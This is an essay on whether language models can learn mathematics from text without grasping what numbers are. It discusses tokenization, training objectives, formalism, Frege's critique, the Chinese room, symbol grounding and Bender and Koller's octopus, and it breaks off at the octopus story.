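# Whether mathematical competence can be learned from text without understanding what numbers are

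## What the question asks

Both the philosophy of mathematics and the study of neural networks bear on whether a system can learn mathematics from text without understanding what numbers are. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether mathematics is about anything or is closer to a game played with signs. Language models gave this dispute a practical form. A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights) trained to predict the next piece of a text. A model that has received only text has never counted or shared out physical objects, yet such models now calculate, solve competition problems and write proofs.

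### What a language model receives

A language model receives text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single digits or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer gives each distinct token an identifier, which *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes as an integer between 1 and the size of the vocabulary. These identifiers are arbitrary, so the token "7" may have the identifier 22 or 9,041, and the identifier for "8" need not be next to it. In one experiment, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gave every integer from 0 to 13,000 its own token and shuffled the identifiers at random before training, so that the networks had to learn the order of the numbers from the sequences in which the tokens occurred.

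Inside the network, each identifier selects a list of numbers, the token's embedding, which training adjusts. Any likeness between "7" and "8" has to be learned in these embeddings. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, point out that models learn embeddings independently of the values that the numerals denote. They ask how often "153" would have to appear in the training text before a model could tell how it differs from 154. Tokenizers also split long numerals into pieces. Early Llama models and the Qwen models split every numeral into single digits, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for each numeral of one, two or three digits. If a tokenizer cuts from the left in threes, 1234 becomes "123" followed by "4", and neither piece corresponds to the thousand. Although the labels are arbitrary,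 their arrangement follows the decimal system in every numeral of the training text, and a learner can pick up a good deal from that.

The training signal is simple. At each place in a text the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that in fact came next. The right answers are the same text shifted by one place, so nobody has to supply them separately. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ the average penalty, called cross-entropy, is

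$$L=-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\log p(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that followed. Suppose the text runs "two plus two is four". A network that gives "four" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11 at that place, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs about 2.3. The program then changes the weights slightly so as to lower the penalty. Nothing here rewards a near miss. Two networks that both give "four" a probability of 0.1 incur the same penalty, even if one put the rest on "five" and the other on "ninety". Dutulescu and colleagues describe the standard penalty as one that treats number tokens as unrelated classes.

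This describes the task but leaves open how a network comes to do it well. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that simple objectives can produce elaborate mechanisms, and that one has to look inside the network to find out which.

### Training with checked answers

Developers often follow next-token training with a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes whole answers of its own, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more probable. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

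$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is an answer from the model $\pi$, and $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The other term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself. In mathematics the check may compare the answer with a known result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists as checkers SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, and Lean and Isabelle, which verify formal proofs.

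Next-token training pushes a model towards whatever people wrote, mistakes included. If most of the training text gave seven eights as fifty-four, a good predictor would give fifty-four too. Training that checks the model's answers rewards correctness instead, without showing the model how to solve the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the model trying its own solutions and training reinforcing those that reach the right answer. A checker that looks only at the last line will therefore also reward a bad argument that happens to give the right number, whereas a proof checker such as Lean would reject it.

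"Learned from text" only loosely describes a model that was also trained on which of its own answers were right, since part of its skill comes from that feedback. If such a model does arithmetic well, that doesn't refute a critic who holds that text alone cannot teach arithmetic. But the feedback doesn't give the model any contact with actual quantities, such as five apples, because it comes from a program that compares strings or applies rules.

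### Three questions in one

People who disagree over whether a language model "really" does mathematics are often answering different questions:

1. Can anyone do mathematics without referents, that is, without the things that the symbols stand for, such as the number five for the numeral "5"?
2. Does a network acquire mathematics as a procedure, or as a store of answers?
3. Does what the network acquires amount to knowing what numbers are?

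Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A pocket calculator follows a procedure for every sum, but few people would say it knows what a number is. A child who has learned the times tables by rote may only be recalling stored answers and still know what seven sweets are. A philosopher who believes that numerals name real objects can accept that a machine with no access to those objects gets its sums right.

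### Mathematics without referents

A formal system consists of symbols, axioms (strings that one may write down at the start) and rules of inference for getting new strings from old ones. One can apply the rules without knowing what the symbols stand for. Take a system with the symbols `o`, `#` and `@` and the single axiom `o#o@oo`. One rule permits adding an `o` at the very front of a string together with another at the very end. The other permits adding an `o` just before the `@` together with another at the very end. Using the front rule once and the other rule twice gives

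`o#o@oo` → `oo#o@ooo` → `oo#oo@oooo` → `oo#ooo@ooooo`

An interpretation assigns objects and relations to the symbols so that the axioms are true. (Logicians call this a "model" of the axioms, in a sense unrelated to language models.) If a run of `o`s stands for its length, `#` for "plus" and `@` for "equals", the last string means that 2 + 3 = 5. If `#` instead stands for "equals" and `@` for "taken from", the same string means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5, which is also true, as is every other string that the rules produce. Someone can derive the strings without choosing between these readings or having either in mind.

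A system can easily produce correct sums by following rules for manipulating numerals, even if the numerals don't refer to anything for it. Philosophers dispute whether mathematics is only this kind of derivation, since someone chose these particular rules because they fit addition.

### A procedure or a store of answers

Competence here means that a learner of any kind can pass tests by answering new questions correctly and producing valid proofs. This definition leaves out how the learner reaches its answers and whether it understands them, so those questions can be asked separately. Questions can be new to different degrees. In *Can neural networks do arithmetic?*, a survey of work up to 2023, Testolin (2023) distinguishes tests on unseen values within the range of the training numbers (interpolation) from tests on values outside it (extrapolation), such as sums with longer numerals. It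 can also be hard to ensure that test questions are new. Testolin reports that several early collections of word problems were so repetitive that simple tricks solved a large share of the items, in some cases without using the question.

Modular arithmetic gives tighter control. It keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus, as a clock does. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12:

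$$9+5\equiv 2 \pmod{12}$$

With modulus 12 there are only 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs to add, so an experimenter can list every question and keep some back as a test. The same is true of multiplication, and when the modulus is prime, multiplying two nonzero numbers amounts to adding exponents called discrete logarithms.

A lookup table has a separate entry for each question. If 100 of the 144 clock sums are written on cards, the cards don't contain the answers to the other 44. Someone could get 5 + 9 from the card for 9 + 5 by swapping the numbers, but they would then be using a rule as well as the cards. A learned algorithm is a procedure in a network's weights whose parts are each used for many inputs. For example, "add, then subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more" solves all 144 sums with the same two steps, including any left out of training.

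*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the n-gram that Claude Shannon used to model English in 1948 as an explicit lookup table, calculated from sample text, for the token that follows a given run of *n* others. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that passes for intelligent by using an enormous table of inputs and outputs. A table is feasible for clock sums, but for ordinary addition it soon becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain. A model that reliably added numbers of that length could not be relying on a table of whole sums, but it could still be using a mix of smaller tables and rules of thumb.

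Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single language model may recite memorised fragments, exploit shallow correlations or run compact procedures, depending on the task. If so, there is no general answer to whether language models follow procedures or retrieve stored material, and researchers have to ask about each task separately.

### What "understanding numbers" has been taken to mean

Psychologists who study children often take understanding numbers to mean grasping quantity. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* opens with Emma, aged two and a half, who counts her crackers: "One, two, three." When her father asks how many she has, she recites the list again, and when he asks for two, she hands him all three. Emma can predict the next word of the count, but she lacks the cardinality principle, which is that each number word refers only to sets of exactly that size and the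 last word of a count gives the size of the whole set. Children typically learn this principle at three or four. Psychologists also study knowledge of order, and *Common and distinct predictors of non-symbolic and symbolic ordinal number processing* distinguishes cardinal facts (there are five dots) from ordinal facts (2 comes after 1 and before 3). Text is full of ordinal facts, and Emma's counting shows that a learner can know some of them without knowing cardinal facts.

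On another account, a person understands numbers if they can apply them to things like crackers, planets or votes. Gottlob Frege, the German logician whose criticism of formalism shaped the later debate, held that arithmetic is more than a game only because it can be applied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011) recounts. A language model can partly apply numbers in words, by choosing the right operation for a problem about crackers, but it would need more than text to hand someone two crackers.

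Understanding numbers can also mean knowing how they relate to one another, for example that 5 follows 4, that it is the sum of 2 and 3, and that it is prime. This fits the idea that numbers are positions in a structure and that nothing else about them matters to mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* traces the modern form of this idea to Paul Benacerraf in 1965. The most demanding account draws on platonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) describes as the view that there are mathematical objects "whose existence is independent of us and our language, thought, and practices". On this account, understanding "5" means having the right one of these abstract objects in mind, and it is not obvious how people do that, let alone networks.

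Work on language models uses testable definitions. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) divides numerical competence into representational and procedural grounding. Representational grounding requires an internal representation that preserves the order and size of numbers and treats 0.5, ½ and 50% as the same value. Procedural grounding requires arithmetic that stays correct even on numbers longer or larger than those in training. Ni notes that a model with only procedural grounding could carry out an algorithm while treating its inputs and outputs as opaque symbols. In philosophy, "grounding" means the connection of symbols to something outside the symbols, such as perception, action or use. Ni cites that tradition but uses a weaker definition, which a well-ordered representation inside the network would meet wherever the order came from.

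Ordinary mathematics scores do little to decide between these accounts. *SenseMath* (2026) observes that the usual measures mainly test whether a model can carry out a reasoning procedure, and do not separate that ability from a deeper understanding of numerical structure.

### The positions

Formalists hold that mathematics is the transformation of symbols by fixed rules, so "3 + 1 = 0" is correct if one can derive it in the system in use, such as arithmetic modulo 4, whether or not the numerals refer to anything. The referential view holds that numerals stand for something, and that nobody can learn what they stand for from the symbols alone. A thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable applies this view to language models. Structuralists hold that arithmetic describes a pattern of relations, which suggests that a learner who knows the relations knows what numbers are.

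The claim that language models only match patterns is different, because it is about the models rather than mathematics. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject it, describe it as the view that a language model is essentially an n-gram table of unprecedented size, with no grasp of the concepts, facts and principles behind the word counts. Someone can reject this claim and still hold the referential view, since a network might run a flawless addition algorithm on numerals that, for it, stand for nothing. A formalist, who does not think numerals need to stand for anything, can accept the claim, and would then object only that the model's answers cannot be trusted beyond the patterns it has stored.

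## The formalist view: mathematics needs rules, not referents

### Thomae's chess comparison

Johannes Thomae, a mathematician and colleague of Frege's at Jena, compared arithmetic with chess in an 1898 textbook on complex analysis. In chess, a bishop is whatever starts on a certain square and moves only diagonally. It may be wood or plastic, and people who play by post may use no pieces at all. Thomae proposed to treat numerals the same way. He wrote that the signs in the "calculating game" have no content except their behaviour under the rules. On the usual reading of this passage, someone who asks what "5" stands for has misunderstood arithmetic, just as someone who asks what a bishop stands for has misunderstood chess.

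That reading comes from Frege, who spent almost fifty pages attacking Thomae in 1903 and took his "signs" to be marks of ink or chalk. Lawrence (2023), in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*, argues that Thomae meant something else. The signs that mattered most to him were infinite decimals, which nobody can write out. Thomae wanted to construct the real numbers from fractions without relying on geometry, so he represented a number such as π by a sequence of finite decimals that approach it, and he added two sequences term by term:

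$$\begin{aligned}\pi&:\ (3;\ 3.1;\ 3.14;\ 3.141;\ \dots)\\ \sqrt2&:\ (1;\ 1.4;\ 1.41;\ 1.414;\ \dots)\\ \pi+\sqrt2&:\ (4;\ 4.5;\ 4.55;\ 4.555;\ \dots)\end{aligned}$$

Thomae counted two sequences as equal if the difference between them shrinks to zero, and showed that sequences obey the usual laws of arithmetic. One can then treat a sequence simply as something to add and multiply, ignoring that it is an endless list of fractions. Lawrence calls this an algebraic perspective and traces it to Kant, who described algebra as operating on signs by easy rules while forgetting, until the end, what they signify. Thomae illustrated the shift with chess, where a player looks at a piece of wood and thinks of it only as the black queen.

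Thomae did not deny that numerals can refer. He allowed that "three" has further content in "this equation is of degree three", and he contrasted the arbitrary rules of chess with the rules of arithmetic, which help people understand nature. Stenlund (2018), in *Frege's critique of formalism*, says that Frege fabricated the position he attacked. Alan Weir, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism, has since withdrawn a reading of Thomae that followed Frege's.

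The corrected version of Thomae's view is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the claim that referents are unnecessary. Thomae shows that a person can set referents aside while calculating. That person can still return to them afterwards to count apples or measure a field, while a system trained only on text may have no referents to return to.

### Hilbert's implicit definition

David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of his generation, made the stronger claim that axioms can define the terms they contain. Euclid had begun his geometry by defining a point as "that which has no part". In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), Hilbert did not say what points, lines and planes are and gave only axioms relating them. Frege objected by letter in December 1899 that axioms cannot serve as definitions. Hilbert replied that his points could be any things, even love, law and a chimney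 sweep, so long as the axioms held of them. According to his biographer Otto Blumenthal, he had already remarked in 1891 that one must be able to say "tables, chairs and beer mugs" in place of "points, lines and planes". In a letter of 22 September 1900, quoted at length in *Is mathematics like a game?* (Landsman and Singh, 2023), Hilbert wrote that "a concept can be fixed logically only by its relations to other concepts". The axioms state those relations, so he regarded them as the definitions. Mathematicians later called this implicit definition.

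A small example shows what he meant. Take two axioms:

1. For any two different points there is exactly one line on which both lie.
2. There are three points that do not all lie on one line.

It follows that two different lines share at most one point. If they shared two, both lines would contain that pair, but under the first axiom only one line can. Now let the "points" be Ann, Ben and Carla, and let the "lines" be three committees, one for each pair of them. Both axioms hold, so two different committees share at most one member. The proof needs no change because it uses no facts about points beyond those in the axioms.

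The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* point out that Hilbert stated his axioms for geometry in ordinary German, not in a formal language. Words such as "every" and "exactly one" therefore kept their usual meanings. Only the geometrical terms became placeholders, so he had not yet turned geometry into a game with signs. In his later work he also wrote down the rules of inference.

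### Four positions called formalism

Philosophers use "formalism" for several positions, which differ over what "2 + 2 = 4" says.

Game formalists hold that a mathematical statement describes nothing and is correct only because the rules allow someone to write it. Philosophers who doubt that abstract objects exist find this view attractive, since people can play a game with signs without accepting that infinitely many numbers exist.

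Term formalists hold that equations are meaningful and that their numerals refer to symbols, so arithmetic is a theory of expressions. The American logician Haskell Curry held a similar view, that mathematical statements report what one can prove in a given formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does little to help someone who wants to avoid abstract objects, because most of the infinitely many possible expressions have never been written down. If arithmetic is about symbols, a language model trained on text has, oddly, been trained on examples of arithmetic's actual subject matter.

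Deductivists take the equation 2 + 2 = 4 to mean that if some objects and operations satisfy the axioms of arithmetic, then the equation holds of them. Bertrand Russell gave the classic formulation in 1903, when he defined pure mathematics as the class of all propositions of the form "p implies q". Unlike game formalists, deductivists think that mathematicians assert something true. But what they assert doesn't depend on which objects the numerals stand for, which fits Hilbert's geometry of 1899 well.

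Hilbert's programme of the 1920s divided mathematics into two parts. He regarded elementary statements about particular finite numbers as meaningful, and explained them using strokes on paper, where putting || next to || gives ||||. Statements about completed infinities belonged to an "ideal" part, whose formulas he was willing to treat as uninterpreted. The ideal part would be justified if it was useful, and safe in the sense that any finite statement proved with its help could also be proved by finite methods alone.

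Mathematicians had made such detours long before. In the sixteenth century Rafael Bombelli applied the known formula for cubic equations to $x^3=15x+4$ and obtained

$$x=\sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}}+\sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}}=(2+\sqrt{-1})+(2-\sqrt{-1})=4$$

When Bombelli solved $x^3 = 15x + 4$ in the sixteenth century, nobody could say what $\sqrt{-1}$ stood for. He gave rules for calculating with it, the two terms containing it cancelled, and he got 4, which is a correct solution. This is perhaps the best historical evidence for formalism, since symbols with no agreed referent led to correct mathematics. A critic can reply that the equation and the answer were about ordinary numbers, which Bombelli understood. Hilbert planned to prove that using such symbols never leads to false results about ordinary numbers, but most logicians think Gödel's work of 1931 ruled out such a proof. Hilbert never claimed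 that "2 + 2 = 4" is meaningless, so his view doesn't support the claim that all of mathematics lacks content.

### 2 + 2 = 4 as symbol rewriting

Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, uses the symbol `0` and a symbol `S`, usually read as "the next number after". Two of its axioms govern addition:

- `x + 0 = x`
- `x + S(y) = S(x + y)`

The numeral `2` abbreviates `S(S(0))`, and `4` abbreviates `S(S(S(S(0))))`. One may substitute any expressions for `x` and `y`, and may replace the left side of an equation with the right side wherever the left side occurs.

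| String | What permits the step | Referent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| `2 + 2` | starting string | no |
| `S(S(0)) + S(S(0))` | the abbreviation for `2`, twice | no |
| `S(S(S(0)) + S(0))` | second axiom, with `S(S(0))` for `x` and `S(0)` for `y` | no |
| `S(S(S(S(0)) + 0))` | second axiom, with `S(S(0))` for `x` and `0` for `y` | no |
| `S(S(S(S(0))))` | first axiom, with `S(S(0))` for `x` | no |
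| `4` | the abbreviation for `4` | no |

Whoever carries this out has to tell an `S` from a `0`, match brackets and copy strings without error, but doesn't have to know that `S` means "next". They could read `0` as the number one, `S` as doubling and `+` as multiplication. Both axioms remain true, and the same six lines then prove that 4 × 4 = 16.

The same kind of rewriting can also prove general laws. The first axiom is `x + 0 = x`, but deriving `0 + x = x` requires a further rule, induction. Induction lets us write a formula for every `x` once we have derived it for `0` and derived it for `S(x)` from the formula for `x`. For `0`, the formula is `0 + 0 = 0`, an instance of the first axiom. For `S(x)`, the second axiom turns `0 + S(x)` into `S(0 + x)`, and the formula assumed for `x` turns that into `S(x)`. This short derivation proves the result for infinitely many sums, and induction,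 like the other rules, depends only on the shapes of the formulas.

### How a proof checker works

People rarely write proofs at this level of detail. Landsman and Singh mention that the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 in Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* takes hundreds of pages, counting the preparation. In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) stress that even very careful prose proofs leave out a lot of logical detail that a formal version must contain. Computers made it practical to fill in that detail and check it.

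In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user states a theorem in a formal language and gives commands called tactics, each representing a step or a strategy. The program applies each tactic and returns what remains to be proved. Lean assembles a complete formal proof from the tactics, and a relatively small component called the kernel checks it against a fixed list of rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the tactics.

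The kernel can do this by inspecting form alone because Lean treats a statement as a type (a kind of expression) and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, the statement "if A, then if B, then A" is the type of a function that accepts a proof of A, then a proof of B, and returns a proof of A. The expression $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x$, which accepts two inputs and returns the first, has that type and is therefore a proof. The kernel needs no information about A or B to confirm this. Lean's definition of addition for whole numbers follows the two Peano equations above, so the kernel can verify 2 + 2 = 4 by reducing both sides to the same expression.

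A checker therefore shows that verifying mathematics, at least, requires no grasp of referents. But it does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so `2 - 3` equals `0`. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction may misread a theorem that Lean has correctly verified. Someone who knows the intended meaning has to compare it with the formal definitions. Asperti and colleagues make the related point that an informal argument in prose may have several plausible formal translations.

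### Truth as correct rule-following

Landsman and Singh, in the 2025 version of their paper, develop the formalist idea into an account of mathematical truth. If $T$ is a formal system with its rules of inference and $\varphi$ is a sentence, they write $T\vdash\varphi$ for the claim that one can derive $\varphi$ in $T$. Only claims of this second kind are true or false, in their view. Thus "7 + 5 = 12" is neither, whereas

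$$\mathrm{PA}\vdash(7+5=12)$$

is true, where PA is Peano arithmetic, and a derivation is what makes it true. They adapt a comparison by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, in which axioms correspond to the opening position in chess, rules of inference to the permitted moves, and a theorem to a position that legal play can reach. It makes no sense to call a chess position true, but it is a matter of fact whether one can reach it legally.

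Landsman and Singh accept the awkward consequences of this view. If some eccentric system let someone derive 7 + 5 = 10, it would be true that the equation can be derived there, just as it is true that 7 + 5 = 12 can be derived in ordinary arithmetic. The system would just be useless for counting. Seven apples and five apples do make twelve apples, but Landsman and Singh follow Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating 7 + 5 = 12 as a yardstick for judging such facts rather than a description of them. People first found by experience that such groups come to twelve, then hardened the finding into a rule, and now use the rule to judge experience. Someone who calculates 25 × 25 and gets 615 has made a mistake, not discovered a new fact about multiplication.

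Their main argument for moving truth in this way is that mathematicians who disagree about foundations can still agree on what follows from each set of rules. Rival foundations may give contradictory results, and it's hard to say which is true. L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected much of Hilbert's mathematics, could still admit that Hilbert's theorems were correct by Hilbert's standards. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that 7 + 5 = 12 is more certain than any theory of truth, and Landsman and Singh themselves call for readers to "get used to" the idea that 7 + 5 = 12 isn't true.

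They also don't think that symbols governed by rules are meaningless. They take from Wittgenstein the view that the use of a sign is its meaning, so a numeral has a meaning even though it has no referent, and anyone who masters its use has grasped that meaning. They concede that mathematics involves more than legal moves. Chess players aim at checkmate, for which mathematics has no clear counterpart, and even a stubborn formalist will try out interpretations and pictures when looking for a proof. Referents, or at least imagined ones, might therefore help people find proofs, even though checking a proof doesn't require them.

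### From rules to language models

Landsman and Singh write about human practice, but their position can be extended to language models. If arithmetic consists only of its rules, and text displays those rules, then text contains everything a learner of arithmetic needs. Textbooks print the two equations for addition, and many worked sums show them in use. On this view, a model doesn't lack any part of arithmetic just because it has never seen an apple. Anyone who rejects this conclusion on philosophical grounds has to argue, as Frege did, that numerals have a content that the rules don't give them.

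A formalist should also acknowledge that following rules is different from inferring them from examples. Lean's programmers wrote its rules into the kernel, so the kernel didn't have to infer them from finished proofs. A language model starts with no rules of arithmetic in its weights and would have to infer them from its training text, which is like learning chess from the records of many games and some pages of the rulebook.

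Examples alone do not determine a rule. Suppose a learner has seen only whole-number sums with totals below 12, such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 9 = 11. Both ordinary addition and addition on a 12-hour clock fit these examples. The two rules give different answers for 9 + 5, which is 14 in ordinary addition and 2 on the clock. Examples with larger totals would rule out the 12-hour clock, but any finite set of examples still fits infinitely many rules, and which one a learner adopts depends on the learner as well as the data.

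Learning to state a rule does not by itself teach a model to apply it. A network can learn to complete the sentence "x plus the successor of y equals ..." and still get long sums wrong. Asperti and colleagues describe the first stage of training as teaching a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts, with no explicit mechanism for keeping track of intermediate results. Developers can then train the model on theorems paired with correct Lean proofs, but this teaches it to predict the tokens of valid proofs without giving it the procedure that Lean's kernel uses to check them. Feedback from a proof checker helps, but it covers only the steps that the model tries.

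Children also learn addition from a finite number of examples and explanations, and most end up with the right rule, so having only finite examples does not mean a network must fail. Landsman and Singh treat learning as a "language game by itself" and do not explain how it succeeds. A formalist can say that a network has learned arithmetic if it makes the moves the rules allow, but not whether a particular network has done so.

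## The referential view: symbols alone do not supply meaning

The referential view holds that numerals stand for numbers, and that a person can use numerals correctly without knowing what numbers are. Frege argued this in 1903 against Thomae and Thomae's teacher Eduard Heine, and most later versions of the argument, including those about computers, repeat part of his.

### Frege's objection from application

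In *Frege Against the Formalists*, the English version of sections 86–137 of the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, Frege imagines giving someone the starting formulas of his logical system and the rules for transforming them. This person has no idea what any of the signs mean and must derive theorem 71 of the first volume. Frege conceded that they might succeed, perhaps by the same steps he had used, though ignoring the meanings would make the work much harder. So he did not take a correct derivation as proof of understanding, and a machine that proves theorems is not a counterexample to his view.

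Frege's first objection is that if arithmetic were only a game with signs, nothing would explain why it applies to the world. He argued that people can apply equations because equations express thoughts, which positions on a chessboard do not, and that only this applicability makes arithmetic a science rather than a game. In ordinary arithmetic, one may write "8" in place of "3 + 5" because both designate the same number, so the swap never turns a truth into a falsehood. A formalist who ignores what the signs designate cannot give this reason. Frege remarked that, for the formalist, a rule replacing "3 − 5" with "2" would be as good as any other, so long as it did not conflict with the rest.

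He also argued that the formalists could not leave the matter to physicists. The same number can be a ratio of lengths, time intervals, masses or moments of inertia. An explanation of why arithmetic works for all of these has to be general, so it belongs to arithmetic rather than to any one science.

A formalist can answer, as Thomae did, that the rules of arithmetic are not arbitrary like those of chess. Deductivists, who read a theorem as a claim about whatever satisfies the axioms, have a fuller answer. Three apples and five apples make eight because apples put together in a bowl behave as the axioms of addition require. Drops of water do not, since two drops can merge into one. This explains why 3 + 5 = 8 holds for apples but can fail for drops, without assuming that there is an object called 8.

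The reply is good, but Frege is still partly right. Someone has to find out that apples fit the axioms and drops of water don't, and they can't do that by deriving results within the system.

### The game and the theory of the game

Frege's other objection is that formalists use the arithmetic they claim to do without. Theorems about chess, such as that a bishop on a white square can never reach a black one, belong to the theory of chess and not to the game itself. Thomae's textbook claimed to prove that the four operations always give a unique result, except in division by zero. That is a statement about the calculating game, and Frege insisted that only meaningful arithmetic could prove it. A formalist who wants to show that no derivation ends in `0 = S(0)` faces the same problem, because the proof must cover derivations of any finite number of steps, which requires reasoning about whole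 numbers.

Frege also found that Thomae's rules for the game of arithmetic worked only for readers who already knew what the symbols meant. The rules are general laws such as *a* + *a*′ = *a*′ + *a*, which treat all numerals alike. They don't distinguish a 2 from a 3, permit replacing "1 + 1" with "2", or turn "(3 + 2) − 2" into "3". One law even lets a player replace "2" with "(2 : 0) · 0", although Thomae called division by zero meaningless. And because the laws are written as equations, the same row of marks has to be both a position in the game and a statement of its rules. Frege compared this to stating the rules of chess by arranging chessmen on the board.

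Later formalists filled the gaps in the list. The Peano equations for addition leave nothing for a reader to supply, and Lean's kernel applies its rules without a reader. Thomae may have relied on ordinary arithmetic deliberately. He introduced his operations for someone who already had the concept of a whole number and could count. On Lawrence's reading, Thomae found the formal standpoint useful for certain purposes but did not want to adopt it for the whole of mathematics.

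The point about theorems is harder to answer. Hilbert conceded it when he treated statements about finite rows of strokes as meaningful. Landsman and Singh also concede it, since they treat "one can derive 7 + 5 = 12 in Peano arithmetic" as a true statement about strings. Reasoning about all possible strings is about as complicated as reasoning about whole numbers, so Frege's objection seems to succeed against anyone who holds that no arithmetic has content. But it does not show that a player needs the theory, since a pocket calculator adds correctly without proving anything about addition.

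### The Chinese room

In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle applied this gap between following rules and understanding to computers. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he uses the book to choose which characters to write in return, purely by the shapes of the characters he receives. His replies are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose a slip reads 三加五等于几 ("what does three plus five equal?") and the rules lead him to write 八 ("eight"). The man knows what eight is, but he doesn't know that 八 means eight, or that he has just done a sum. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

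The best-known answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, book and paper. Searle responded by letting the man memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea what 八 means. Defenders of the reply answer that a second system could run in the man's head and understand things he does not, much as one computer can run two programs that share no data. Whether that is reasonable or evasive depends on what one already thinks understanding is. No observation could settle the question, because Searle stipulated at the start that the room's answers are perfect.

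Numerals are an awkward example for Searle in one respect. A man who handled enough slips about sums could probably work out which characters were numerals, because few other words combine so regularly. Scholars have done something similar with Linear A, a Bronze Age script from Crete. They cannot read its language, but they can read its numerals, and they identified a word for "total" because the amounts listed above it add up to the amount beside it. Those scholars could already count, however. Their success shows that someone who has the idea of eight can use patterns to work out which sign means eight, but it does not show that the patterns could supply the idea.

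### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get a meaning that does not depend on an outside reader. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. A number word such as 八 might be defined as "one more than 七", 七 as "one more than 六", and so on down to 一, whose definition would use some other unknown word.

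Harnad's solution was to connect a small stock of basic symbols to things the learner can pick out with the senses, and to build the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without seeing one. Number words suit this scheme because a child can learn "one", "two" and "three" from small groups of objects and reach larger numbers through "one more than". People have to learn large numbers in some such way, since nobody can recognise 7,853 things at a glance. Searle would not have accepted the solution. He had already considered fitting the room with a television camera and concluded that the man would only receive more meaningless symbols.

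It is unclear what the learner is supposed to perceive. Frege pointed out in 1884 that a pile of playing cards has no number until someone says whether to count cards or packs. A learner therefore needs to know what to count as well as what to look at.

Frege thought that everything thinkable can be counted. That includes words, so a learner who has only text can still find examples of number in it. The phrase "three colours: red, green and blue", for instance, puts three colour words next to the word "three". No text contains a coconut in this way, so an argument that works for "coconut" may not apply unchanged to "three". It would take experiments to find out whether language models make any use of such examples.

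### Form and communicative intent

The most discussed application of these ideas to language models is by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, that is, the things a speaker may want to get across, then

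$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

is the set of pairs $(e,i)$ in which someone can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding means getting from $e$ to the right $i$. A cashier and a pupil may both say "eight", one to state a price and the other to answer a sum. What is constant across such uses is the conventional meaning of the word, and Bender and Koller require that this too connect with something outside language, against which one could test whether a sentence is true.

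Their main argument is that next-token training supplies only expressions, so the learner sees only the first half of each pair and cannot learn which second half belongs to it. The argument applies to any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its size. It does not apply to systems that receive further information, so a model that has also trained on checked answers is no longer a pure case of string prediction.

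Intents can be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, as well as physical things. Bender and Koller likewise describe "the world of arithmetic" as external to language. A formalist would object that there is no world of arithmetic beyond the rules for the signs. For number words, then, the definition assumes part of what the two sides dispute.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. It eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

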